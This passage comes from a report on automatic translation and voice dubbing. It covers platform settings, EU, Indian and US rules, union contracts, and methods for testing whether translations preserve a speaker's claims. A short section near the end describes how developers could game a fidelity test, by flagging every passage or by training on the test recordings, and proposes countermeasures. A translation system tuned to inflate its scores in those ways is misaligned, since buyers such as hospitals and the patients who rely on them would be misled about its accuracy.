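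heise online also noticed that YouTube's automatic subtitles followed the text of the dub. A viewer who switched on German subtitles to check the German voice would see the same mistranslation in both. They would seem to confirm each other, although one was a copy of the other.

The complaints continued into spring. PPC Land (2025) quoted a Brazilian viewer who preferred the English voice in English videos and kept having to switch back from Portuguese. The only general workaround was to set all of YouTube to English. Creators at the time could choose to review every dub or only those in languages that YouTube considered experimental, and YouTube published the others automatically by default.

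It took more than a year, but by January 2026 viewers could list the languages they wanted to hear in the original. YouTube announced this in February as a Preferred Language setting. Lee found that people who watch without logging in and refuse cookies still had to change the audio track for every video or install a browser extension.

X moved faster. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on April 1 that many users found automatic translation intrusive and inaccurate with idioms and context, and that they couldn't switch it off. A week later X had added a control behind a gear icon, but readers who want every post in the original have to turn translation off separately for each language.

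These changes all give the audience more choice, but they mostly help people who know the original language. Someone who needs the translation gains nothing from being able to turn it off. Speakers also gain little, because they cannot change other people's settings.

### The case for switching it on for everyone

Automatic translation most helps people who would never look for it. A Thai gardener with 300 subscribers has no budget for dubbing and may never open the advanced settings. If YouTube asked creators before translating their videos, large channels with staff would probably agree, and the gardener would do nothing. An English speaker searching for help with orchids would then never find the gardener's video.

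Cubbins makes a similar argument about X, where automatic translation removes a long-standing barrier for people who post in languages other than English. The people who benefit have little reason to write to a newspaper about it, so a company that listened only to complaints might withdraw a feature many of them rely on.

Much of the harm from a dubbing error falls on the speaker, and leaving dubbing on is poor evidence of consent. heise online suggests that creators leave it on because they don't know how bad it sounds, or because they hope for a larger audience, and only the second group has made a choice. Default dubbing can also affect people who aren't creators, such as guests and bystanders.

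Requiring creators to approve every dub would protect speakers better, but many good dubs would never be released because their creators no longer log in. Different permissions can have different defaults. Translation in a plain voice can reasonably be on by default, as long as viewers can switch to the original with one tap and the creator is notified. Voice cloning and lip alteration should stay off until the person shown agrees, because a gardener's advice, for example, is just as useful in a stock voice. Dubs of videos about medicine, law or accusations against named people should wait for review, even if some are never reviewed.

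Companies should also let creators edit the text. A creator who has found a wrong verb has already done the hardest part of the checking, but the current design doesn't let them correct it.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to their output, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026). The European Commission (2026) set out its interpretation of the article in guidelines published on July 20, though courts could still revise that interpretation.

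The article distinguishes providers, which supply an AI system, from deployers, which use one professionally. Providers have to mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. The Commission exempts machine translations of text, which it classes with spellchecking as minor alterations. It does not exempt realistic speech in a specific person's voice, so a dub in a cloned voice needs a mark even though a written translation of the same words does not.

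That exemption applies only if the translation doesn't substantially change the content, and the Commission counts a change as substantial when it affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". Grok's version of Modi's greeting would surely fail that test, but a provider can't tell in advance which of its translations will fail, so in practice the exemption is likely to cover both good and bad translations.

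Deployers must disclose deep fakes. The Act defines these as AI-made or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people or things and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The definition does not require an intention to deceive or a lack of consent. The Commission's examples include audio that clones the voices of a newspaper podcast's regular presenters and a guest.

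The examples do not include an authorised dub, so its status has to be inferred. The Commission gives weight to what the audience expects, and a viewer who knows that a film is dubbed isn't deceived by the German dialogue. But it also tells deployers to consider children, older people and others who know little about AI. It does not class a radio broadcast as a deep fake if an AI system adjusts the sound without altering the words or the way people speak. A dub in a cloned voice alters both, and it probably counts as a deep fake if the lip movements are also matched and the audience is the general public.

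If it does, people must be able to see or hear the disclosure at first exposure without special tools, so a watermark alone is not enough. When people are likely to join partway through, the deployer should repeat the notice where possible. A disclosure that people can easily overlook is also inadequate, so a label in a video's description may not be enough.

It is less clear who has to provide the disclosure. A creator who regularly earns money from videos counts as a professional, but someone who posts purely as a hobby is not a deployer. Reed Smith notes that platforms that only distribute other people's AI content aren't deployers either. YouTube, however, makes the dub with its own system and may publish it before the creator has looked at it. The Commission regards a platform as a deployer when it uses an AI system under its own authority for its own professional purposes. This could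 cover a dub made by default, though the guidelines don't discuss the case.

Live translation may be exempt from the marking rule. The Commission allows an exception for content that people consume immediately and nobody records, if marking isn't technically feasible and the audience knows that AI produced it. This could cover a translated phone call but not a recorded meeting.

Under the guidelines, a label doesn't replace consent or another legal basis under data protection law, which deployers need when they depict a living person. They must also respect national rights over a person's image and voice. Penalties for breaking Article 50 itself can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

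The guidelines come closest to protecting accuracy in a rule about written text. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest has to label it, unless a competent person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The review has to include checking facts, not just correcting grammar. A reviewed translation of a human-written article qualifies for this exemption, which lapses if an AI system makes a substantive change after the review.

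This would be a good model for dubs. A dub that a bilingual person had checked could carry a different label from an unchecked one, and lose that label whenever the platform regenerated the track. The rule currently gives publishers a reason to check text but not speech, because a faithful dub needs the same label as one that reverses the doctor's advice.

Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice published on June 10, 2026. The European Commission and the EU's AI Board judged the code adequate in July. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that signing is voluntary. According to the law firm Philip Lee, deployers who sign agree to disclose deep fakes and to use a common EU icon. Like YouTube's label, the icon can't show which sentence is doubtful.

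### India's exception for translation

India's 2026 rules on synthetic media, in force since February, require platforms to label "synthetically generated information". As quoted in Mondaq's *India’s 2026 IT Rules on Synthetic Media*, the definition covers audio and video that appear real and depict a person or event in a way people are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing. It does not mention text, so it would not cover errors such as Grok's translation of Modi's post or Meta's false report of Siddaramaiah's death.

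The rules make an exception for translation. As the law firm IndiaLaw LLP words it, the exception covers using computers solely to improve accessibility, clarity, translation and similar qualities, in good faith and without "altering, or manipulating any material part of the underlying information". *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes*, by the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, gives subtitles and captions as examples.

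Whether a cloned dub qualifies depends on what counts as a material part of the video. If the speaker's voice counts, no dub qualifies, because every dub replaces it. If the material part is what the speaker said, a faithful dub qualifies, but one that turns "might help" into "will help" doesn't. The second reading resembles the material-change test in *Masson*.

On that reading, the Indian exception is the only rule discussed here that makes the treatment of a translated voice depend on accuracy. The incentive to translate accurately is weak, because a mistranslation may lead to nothing more than a label. A platform also has to decide how to treat dubs before it knows which ones are wrong, and the simplest course is to label them all, regardless of accuracy.

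### Voice rights and union terms in the United States

American protection for a person's voice comes mainly from state laws, which concern permission to use it. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a recognisable voice whether the voice in a recording is real or simulated. According to Respeecher (2026), a company that sells synthetic voices, California's AB 2602 bans hiding broad AI permissions in standard contract wording. Such a law could help an actor who signed away a "simulated voice" without knowing how it would be used, but not a doctor who willingly agreed to cloning and then found that the dub gave the wrong dose.

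SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract set more detailed terms for film and television actors. It required consent for most uses of a digital replica, a computer-made copy of a performer's voice or likeness. The producer had to give a reasonably specific description of the use, and the performer had to sign the consent separately. Producers could still refuse to hire performers who did not consent.

Dubbing was an exception. The union said that earlier agreements already allowed producers to dub performances, so the new contract kept the existing practice. But those agreements date from a time when dubbing normally meant hiring another actor. A German audience that hears a German actor knows that the American star didn't speak the lines, whereas a replica of the star's voice makes it sound as though the star did.

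The 2026 contract reverses the exception. Producers will need consent to dub a performance with a digital replica, but only for pictures that begin principal photography on or after July 1, 2027, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). A film that starts shooting this winter falls under the old rule, even if its dubs come out in 2028. Members ratified the contract with 91.4% in favour, Screen Daily reported.

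The new contract also clarifies which digital changes producers can make without asking the performer again. The changes must stay within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded", and the script must now be one the performer received by the last day they performed the scene. A producer can't write new lines afterwards and treat them as the original script. A dub needs a similar baseline, because a performer can't object to a changed line without a record of the original.

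SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025) confirms that voice actors can earn residuals, payments for continued distribution, when a producer digitally alters their performance into a foreign language. A union contract for translated video games requires consent to generate material from a prompt containing a performer's name, according to Slator's *Screen Actors Guild's New Game Localization Contract Limits AI Use for Dubbing*.

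None of the AI terms in the agents' summary sets a standard for the translation or gives performers the right to hear a dub before its release. Actors can negotiate for both, but lesser-known ones have little power to insist on them.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Speaker's consent | Label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | In force | Left to other laws | Required for deep fakes | Review can replace a label, for text only |
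| India, 2026 rules | In force | Not a condition of the translation exception | Required for synthetic media | May decide whether the translation exception applies |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | In force | Required for many uses | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| California, AB 2602 | In force | Sets limits on consent in contracts | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| SAG-AFTRA, 2026 contract | In force, with dubbing consent from July 2027 | Required | Not addressed | Not addressed |

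Older laws can fill some of the gap. A speaker seriously harmed by a false dub may be able to sue for defamation, but only after the audience has heard it, and *Masson* shows how hard it may be for a public figure to win.

### Altered lips with the actors' own words

AI can alter actors' lips to match a translation without synthesizing their voices. For the 2025 English release of the Swedish science-fiction film *Watch the Skies*, the original actors re-recorded their lines in English, and the company Flawless used AI to change their mouths on screen to match. The American Translators Association's *When AI Doesn’t Replace Jobs* (2025) presents the film as a case in which AI did not replace jobs.

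The software changed the actors' faces, but they spoke the English words themselves. They could question a line that misrepresented the original and decide how much anger or doubt to express. They knew what their characters would appear to say before the software moved their lips, whereas people usually consent to an automatic dub before there is anything to hear.

This method depends on performers who can act in the second language. Many Swedish actors can work in English, but few could repeat the film in Hindi, Turkish and Japanese. The method also costs far more than the Thai gardener could pay. A cheaper version would suit creators who know some of the target language. The software would propose a translation, the creator would correct it and record the difficult sentences, and the synthetic voice would speak the rest.

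### What interpreters ask of AI

Interpreters' guidance focuses more on the person who depends on the translation. In 2024 the SAFE AI Task Force, an American group from across the interpreting field, published ethical principles for AI interpreting that cover the user's autonomy, safety and well-being; openness about the system's quality; and accountability for errors and harm.

These principles are voluntary, but they address questions that the labelling and likeness rules leave open. Autonomy means that a patient can refuse the machine and ask for a human interpreter, even if the doctor has agreed to have their voice cloned. Openness about quality means telling patients that AI is involved and how often it gets a dose wrong in the language concerned, so that they can choose between the machine and a person.

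Accountability is the hardest to apply to a dub. A court interpreter who makes a mistake is present, identifiable and required to correct the record. Suppose a dub gives a dose as 70 milligrams when the doctor said 60. The doctor agreed to the use of their voice but not to the changed dose, and the host who published the episode may not understand the dubbed language. The host has to take the track down, even though Google's system produced the error.

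## Testing a system for fidelity and disclosure

Before buying a translation system, a hospital has to test it or rely on someone else's test to find out how often it gets a dose wrong. Labels and consent settings don't provide this information. Most published tests measure average quality, but the hospital needs to know how often the system changes a claim and whether patients get any warning when it does.

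### How people mark errors

The most careful evaluations start with people who know both languages. Under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained annotators mark the wrong words in a translation, label each error by type, such as fluency or punctuation, and rate its severity. Lavie and colleagues report that a minor error usually takes one point off the score and a major error takes off five.

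*Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced a cheaper scheme, ESA. Annotators mark minor and major errors without classifying them, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. ESA was 32% faster than MQM, and annotators agreed more closely with one another and with their own earlier judgments. WMT, the annual machine translation conference, used ESA for 14 of 16 language pairs in 2025.

Recording errors without their types saves time but makes the results less useful for testing fidelity, because they don't show whether a major error was a garbled place name or a missing "not".

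Annotators also have to judge how severe an error is. WMT's 2026 instructions define a minor error as one that leaves the core message intact, such as an awkward phrase, and a major error as one that confuses the meaning or misrepresents the source. If "This might help some patients" becomes "This can help some patients", annotators may disagree about whether the core message is intact or the translation misrepresents the doctor. Omissions are difficult to mark because the translation contains no wrong word. WMT has a separate field for them, but it records only how serious an omission is, not what is missing.

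### How an average hides a reversed claim

WMT also converts marked errors into a score out of 100, deducting 10 points for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one. Suppose a doctor's talk has 100 passages, and in one of them "No recomiendo este medicamento en el embarazo" ("I don't recommend this drug during pregnancy") is translated as "I recommend this drug during pregnancy". That passage scores 90, and if the rest are perfect, the talk averages 99.9.

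Another system gets every claim right but produces an awkward phrase in 20 of the passages. Its average is 99.5, so it ranks below the system that told pregnant patients to take the drug.

With these deductions, reversing the doctor's advice lowers the average as much as four awkward phrases do. A heavier penalty would change this ranking, but a single error would still affect the average less as the talk got longer. Over 1,000 passages, the same reversal would leave an average of 99.99. The hospital therefore needs a count of changed claims alongside the average.

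### Metrics that rank systems

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so developers often use software such as COMET instead. The standard version of COMET takes the source, the translation and a correct human translation, called a reference, and predicts the score a person would give the translation. Developers then compare systems by their average predicted scores over a test set.

Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic tools with human judgments. The table shows some of their results for the 14 language pairs that had references. A score of 1 would mean full agreement with the human judgments.

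| Tool | What it uses | Which system is better | Which translation of a passage is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | Source and translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| YiSi-1 | Translation and reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| COMET-22 | Source, translation and reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi | Source and translation | 0.526 | 0.484 |

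GPT-4.1 was among the best tools for choosing between systems but did much worse on single passages, where YiSi-1, an older method based on word similarity, ranked first. Errors in individual scores partly cancel out over hundreds of passages, so a tool can rank systems well but still fail to identify a passage that reverses a doctor's advice.

The result for Sentinel-cand is more worrying. The organisers included it as a control because it has no access to the source, so it can't detect that "might" has become "will". It still did about as well as GPT-4.1 and COMETKiwi on single passages. Human scores must therefore depend heavily on qualities apparent from the translation alone, such as fluency. The passages in this test were unusually long and difficult, which may have affected the ranking of the tools.

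In speech translation, a metric can also rank systems well but agree only weakly with people on single passages. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier's HydraQE scored 96.2 out of 100 for ranking systems in the official results of IWSLT, the speech-translation competition, despite its weak agreement with people on single passages. The score for ranking systems can also be unstable. One version of HydraQE scored 65.7 on the development data, which covered only four translation systems, and 96.7 on the final test.

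Unfamiliar subjects are a further risk, since developers build most metrics on WMT material. *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, by Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, tested this with 18,800 human error annotations and found that people and metrics disagree on unfamiliar subjects. A hospital should therefore test a system on medical conversations, whatever it scored on news.

### Checking a translation with questions

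In *AskQE*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) developed an automatic check similar to the question table they showed to English speakers judging Spanish translations. A language model lists the facts in an English sentence, writes questions about them, and compares the answers from the original with those from a back-translation.

Suppose an English-speaking doctor says "I don't recommend this drug during pregnancy", and the Spanish version loses the "don't".

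| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the advice about? | This drug | This drug | 1 |
| When does the advice apply? | During pregnancy | During pregnancy | 1 |
| Does the doctor recommend it? | No | Yes | 0 |

AskQE can turn these matches into a score by averaging them:

score = (match₁ + match₂ + … + matchₙ) ÷ n

The score here is 0.67, which makes the translation look partly successful. The third row is far more useful than the average because it shows what went wrong.

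Ki and colleagues tested AskQE on translations of COVID-19 material into five languages, to which they had deliberately added errors. On one measure of word overlap between answers, translations with spelling mistakes averaged 0.815 and those with altered meanings averaged 0.496. On biomedical translations with real errors, simulated decisions about whether to accept a translation were correct more often with AskQE than with rival tools.

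The method needs some changes before it can test fidelity. Ki and colleagues class a change from "small" to "very small" as minor, but it could be a serious misstatement if the doctor is describing a risk. The questions also have to cover certainty, or a lost hedge will go unnoticed. The researchers expected noise in back-translation to make the check too cautious rather than to hide errors, but a back-translation can hide an error by restoring a hedge that the rendering lost.

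### Checking a translation against the recording

AskQE starts from text, so it can't detect a recognition error or a change of tone. Access to the audio doesn't yet solve this. In May 2026, Züfle and colleagues found that no estimator they tested could reliably judge prosody or gender agreement. They compared the estimators' scores with human ratings of about 5,560 translated passages from English conference talks, and ran two tests in which the correct translation depends on the speaker's voice.

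One test used 1,612 pairs of translations into French, Spanish and Italian, in which the grammar matched the speaker's gender in one version and not in the other. A woman who says "I was tired" is "cansada" in Spanish, for example, while a man is "cansado". The other test used 15,972 pairs from ContraProST, the prosody test. In both, the score was

accuracy = pairs in which the correct translation scored higher ÷ all pairs

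COMETKiwi works from a transcript, so it has no information about the speaker's voice. It scored exactly 50% on prosody because it ranks the same translation higher for both readings of a sentence, which is correct for only one of them. On gender, it scored 55% to 62%, higher than any tool that used the audio. A score slightly above 50% is therefore not evidence that a tool has used the recording.

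Züfle and colleagues retrained a general audio model, which judged ordinary translation quality well. But when it had only the audio, its accuracy was 15% to 36% on gender and 16% to 22% on prosody. Accuracy was below 50% mainly because the model often gave both translations the same score, which the measure counts as a failure. Telling the model to pay attention to the voice didn't consistently help.

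Some models encode information about the voice but don't use it, and the researchers identified two other likely causes. SONAR, a widely used speech encoder, represents sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, which seems to remove differences in voice. The training data also contain very few examples in which the voice determines the right translation, so models get little training in using it.

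Züfle and colleagues recommend their retrained model for judging general quality, or COMETKiwi when computing power is limited. They advise against using any of the tools to judge gender or prosody, so for now a test of stress or tone needs human listeners. All their recordings were in English, and the results could differ for other source languages.

### A proposed test with matched recordings

The test described here is a proposal that combines parts of these published methods. Its examples and scores are invented.

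The testers record pairs of statements that differ in only one feature. The same person speaks both in the same room, as part of the same longer talk so that the system has normal context. In the pair that tests the missing subject, both versions follow "Lo hablé con mi colega" ("I discussed it with my colleague"), which leaves open whether the doctor or the colleague wouldn't prescribe the drug.

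| Feature | Recording A | Recording B | Right behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "Esto podría ayudar" ("This might help") | "Esto ayudará" ("This will help") | Preserve the difference |
| Negation | "Recomiendo este medicamento" ("I recommend this drug") | "No recomiendo este medicamento" ("I don't recommend this drug") | Preserve the difference |
| Attribution | "Según el fabricante, es seguro" ("According to the manufacturer, it's safe") | "Es seguro" ("It's safe") | Preserve the difference |
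| Stress | "Es seguro para *adultos*" ("It's safe for *adults*") | "Es *seguro* para adultos" ("It's *safe* for adults") | Preserve the stress on the matching word |
| Missing subject | "Yo no lo recetaría" ("I wouldn't prescribe it") | "No lo recetaría" ("I" or "my colleague" wouldn't) | Preserve "I" in A; flag the choice of subject in B |
| Inaudible word | "Tome sesenta miligramos" ("Take 60 milligrams") | The same recording with noise over "sesenta" | Preserve the number in A; withhold it in B and tell the listener |

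A system should flag a passage when the recording supports a few readings, and withhold a detail when it has no good basis for any reading. The choice depends on how much the noise covers. If noise hides only the middle of "sesenta" (60), the word could also be "setenta" (70), and "60 or 70" with a flag is better than a gap. The system fails if it gives any notice in a clone of the speaker's voice.

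As in ContraProST, a system passes a pair only if it handles both recordings correctly, so a system that translated every claim with "might" would fail the hedge pairs. The testers should also put noise over words that don't matter, such as "bueno" ("well"), to check whether the system flags every noisy recording.

### The scores

Bilingual annotators compare each rendering with the recording and decide whether it materially changes the claim, as the court did with the quotations in *Masson*. They also record whether the claim became firmer or weaker. A passage needs a flag if its rendering contains a material change or settles something that the recording leaves open. The scores are then:

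changed-claim rate = claims changed or lost ÷ claims in the source

net certainty shift = (claims made firmer − claims made weaker) ÷ claims in the source

flag precision = flags that were needed ÷ all flags

flag recall = flags that were needed ÷ passages that needed one

undisclosed error rate = unflagged passages that needed a flag ÷ all unflagged passages

The testers report the two separate counts alongside the net shift, since the counts can cancel out in it. They also count invented claims per hour of speech, because these correspond to nothing in the source. When a system withholds a clearly audible detail, the testers count the claim as lost, even if the system announces the gap.

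The undisclosed error rate matters most to a listener who can't check anything, because it shows how far to trust a passage without a warning.

### When the better average is the worse choice

Suppose two systems translate a medical talk with 200 passages, each containing one claim. Each system's average score uses WMT's deductions, and every changed claim counts as a major error.

| | System A | System B |
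|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 40 | 160 |
| Changed claims | 12 (6%) | 8 (4%) |
| **Average quality** | **98.9** | **97.6** |
| Claims made firmer / weaker | 7 / 1 | 3 / 2 |
| Net certainty shift | +3.0% | +0.5% |
| Flags, and how many were needed | 4, of which 2 | 12, of which 6 |
| Flag precision | 50% | 50% |
| Flag recall | 17% | 75% |
| **Undisclosed error rate** | **10 of 196 (5.1%)** | **2 of 188 (1.1%)** |

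System A has the better average because its English is smoother. But it changes more claims, usually making them firmer, and discloses only two of its 12 serious errors. A patient who relies on its unflagged passages will be misled by about one in 20 of them, compared with about one in 94 for System B. The hospital should buy System B and accept its clumsy phrasing. For a comedian, whose jokes depend on the phrasing, System A may be the better choice.

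Flag precision is the same for both systems, so a company that published only that figure would conceal the main difference between them.

A real comparison would need more than 200 passages, because the gap between ten undisclosed errors and two could be partly luck. Even a system with no errors in 300 unflagged passages could have a true error rate of about 1%. That rate is too high to accept for drug doses without further testing.

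### What listeners think the speaker said

Ordinary listeners hear a passage once, while annotators can pause and replay it. In a comparison published in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, online workers rated ten translation systems both by ear and from text. The two rankings mostly agreed, but listening sometimes revealed significant differences between systems. This supports testing spoken translations by ear, though the workers judged quality rather than what they thought the speaker had claimed.

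In the proposed listener test, people who know only the target language hear a rendering as the product would deliver it, with the same voice and any flags. They write down what the speaker claimed and rate how firmly, from 0 to 10. A separate group of native speakers does the same for the original. If the Spanish group gives the doctor's claim an average of 4 and the English group gives it 7, the dub has made the doctor sound surer, whether through the wording or the voice.

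People disagree considerably about how much doubt a sentence expresses, so comparing the averages of large groups is safer than comparing individuals. Each listener should hear only one recording from a pair, because the contrast between the two would reveal what the test is about.

If the system raises a flag, the testers also ask the listener who was unsure. A listener who answers "the doctor" has misunderstood the flag, even if the system was right to raise it. Studies of flags have measured whether people notice them, like them and make better decisions with them. Asking who was unsure would show whether a flag leads listeners to mistake the system's uncertainty for the speaker's.

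### Whether speakers would stand by it

The speaker test needs people fluent in both languages. They record statements in one language, hear the system's version in the other, and say whether they would stand by it as their own. If they wouldn't, they explain what is wrong.

The closest published example is *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Ward, de Korte and colleagues, 2026), a competition with four bilingual judges. The researchers took remarks from unscripted conversations and had the original speakers re-enact them in their other language until both people in the conversation were satisfied with the match. The judges compared each of 59 Spanish remarks with three English versions, two from machines and one from the human speaker. Two judges had helped record the material, so they sometimes judged versions of their own remarks.

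On a five-point scale for tone, feeling and intent, the human versions averaged 4.59, the better machine 3.46, and Meta's Seamless 2.98. The researchers also listened to 32 of the remarks and counted 107 things the speakers conveyed beyond the literal words, such as amusement or emphasis. The better machine preserved 30 of them. Hesitancy was among the things that rarely survived, so a speaker who sounded unsure in Spanish would usually sound neutral in English.

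Ward and colleagues told the judges to ignore differences in literal meaning, so a version that reversed the claim could still score well. In a speaker test, testers should ask about the words and the voice together. They should also include a few deliberately altered versions, because speakers know what they meant and may not notice that a rendering says something else.

Speakers may also approve of a dub that makes them sound more confident than they did originally, so a bilingual person who wasn't involved in the recording should judge its accuracy.

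### Disagreement, biased judges and gaming

Human judgments vary even under careful conditions. In the Interspeech competition, the correlation between pairs of judges ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 and averaged 0.61. Ward and colleagues found no sign of real conflict in the judges' discussions. The differences seemed to come from what each judge was most sensitive to.

Narrow questions should reduce this problem. The answer to "Does the doctor say the treatment will work?" depends less on taste than the answer to "How good is this translation?" Before testing any system, the testers can play the recordings to several native speakers and discard any that the speakers interpret differently, unless the ambiguity is deliberate. Three annotators can then judge each rendered passage, and the testers can report the share of passages on which the annotators disagreed. WMT also has all its annotators judge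 some of the same translations, which identifies unreliable annotators better than improvised attention checks do.

Language models could judge more passages than people can, and *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) found some agreement between the errors they mark and those that experts mark. But automatic judges have biases that would distort this test. Lavie and colleagues describe GAMBIT+, a collection of sentences that don't specify a worker's gender, each translated in a masculine and a feminine version. A fair tool would score both versions alike, but every tool in the analysis scored them differently, with average gaps from under 4% to over 100%. Most scored the masculine version higher, except for jobs such as nursing and cleaning. A judge with this bias could give a system a higher score for guessing "he" when the source leaves the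 subject out.

Testers should check an automatic judge against human decisions separately for each feature, because a judge that is reliable on negation may still fail on hedges. The judge should also come from a different company than the translation system, so that it doesn't favour wording typical of its own model family.

Companies could also inflate a system's scores, most easily by having it flag every passage. If System A did this, its recall would rise to 100% and it would have no undisclosed errors, but its precision would fall to 6% because only 12 of its 200 flags would be needed. Testers can prevent this by comparing systems at the same flagging rate, such as one flag for every 20 passages.

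A developer can also cheat more subtly by training a system on the test recordings until it handles those sentences perfectly. To make this harder, testers should keep most of the recordings secret and replace them regularly. They can publish a few examples of each feature so that developers know what the test requires.

### Languages with little data

Automatic scores are least reliable for the languages in which people most need a test. Lavie and colleagues report on almost 12,800 human ratings of translations for 11 language pairs involving Sub-Saharan African languages. Most tools' scores had a correlation below 0.4 with these ratings, and the correlation fell to around 0.1 for translations between Portuguese and Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. Speech tests cover even fewer languages, and IWSLT's 2026 task for automatic scoring included only English speech translated into German and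 Chinese.

Machine-translating an existing set of test sentences would be a poor way to fill the gap. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* found that errors in machine-translated test questions lowered language models' measured accuracy, even when the models could answer the English versions. A fidelity test would have the same problem, because a correct system would appear to fail if the translation had dropped a "might" from the test sentence. Translated sentences would also miss features that English lacks. A Turkish test needs pairs that differ only in whether the speaker vouches for a claim, and a Japanese test needs hedges at the end of the sentence.

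It would be better to record a small set of statements in each language. With 50 pairs for each of the six features, three annotators would judge 600 recordings, making 1,800 judgments in total. Ward and colleagues paid each judge $70 and lunch for a three-hour session that produced 177 ratings. At that rate, the judging would take about ten sessions and cost roughly $700 per system. Recording the statements and finding qualified annotators would add to this, and professional translators charge more than students. Even so, a company with the money to offer dubbing in a language can afford this testing.
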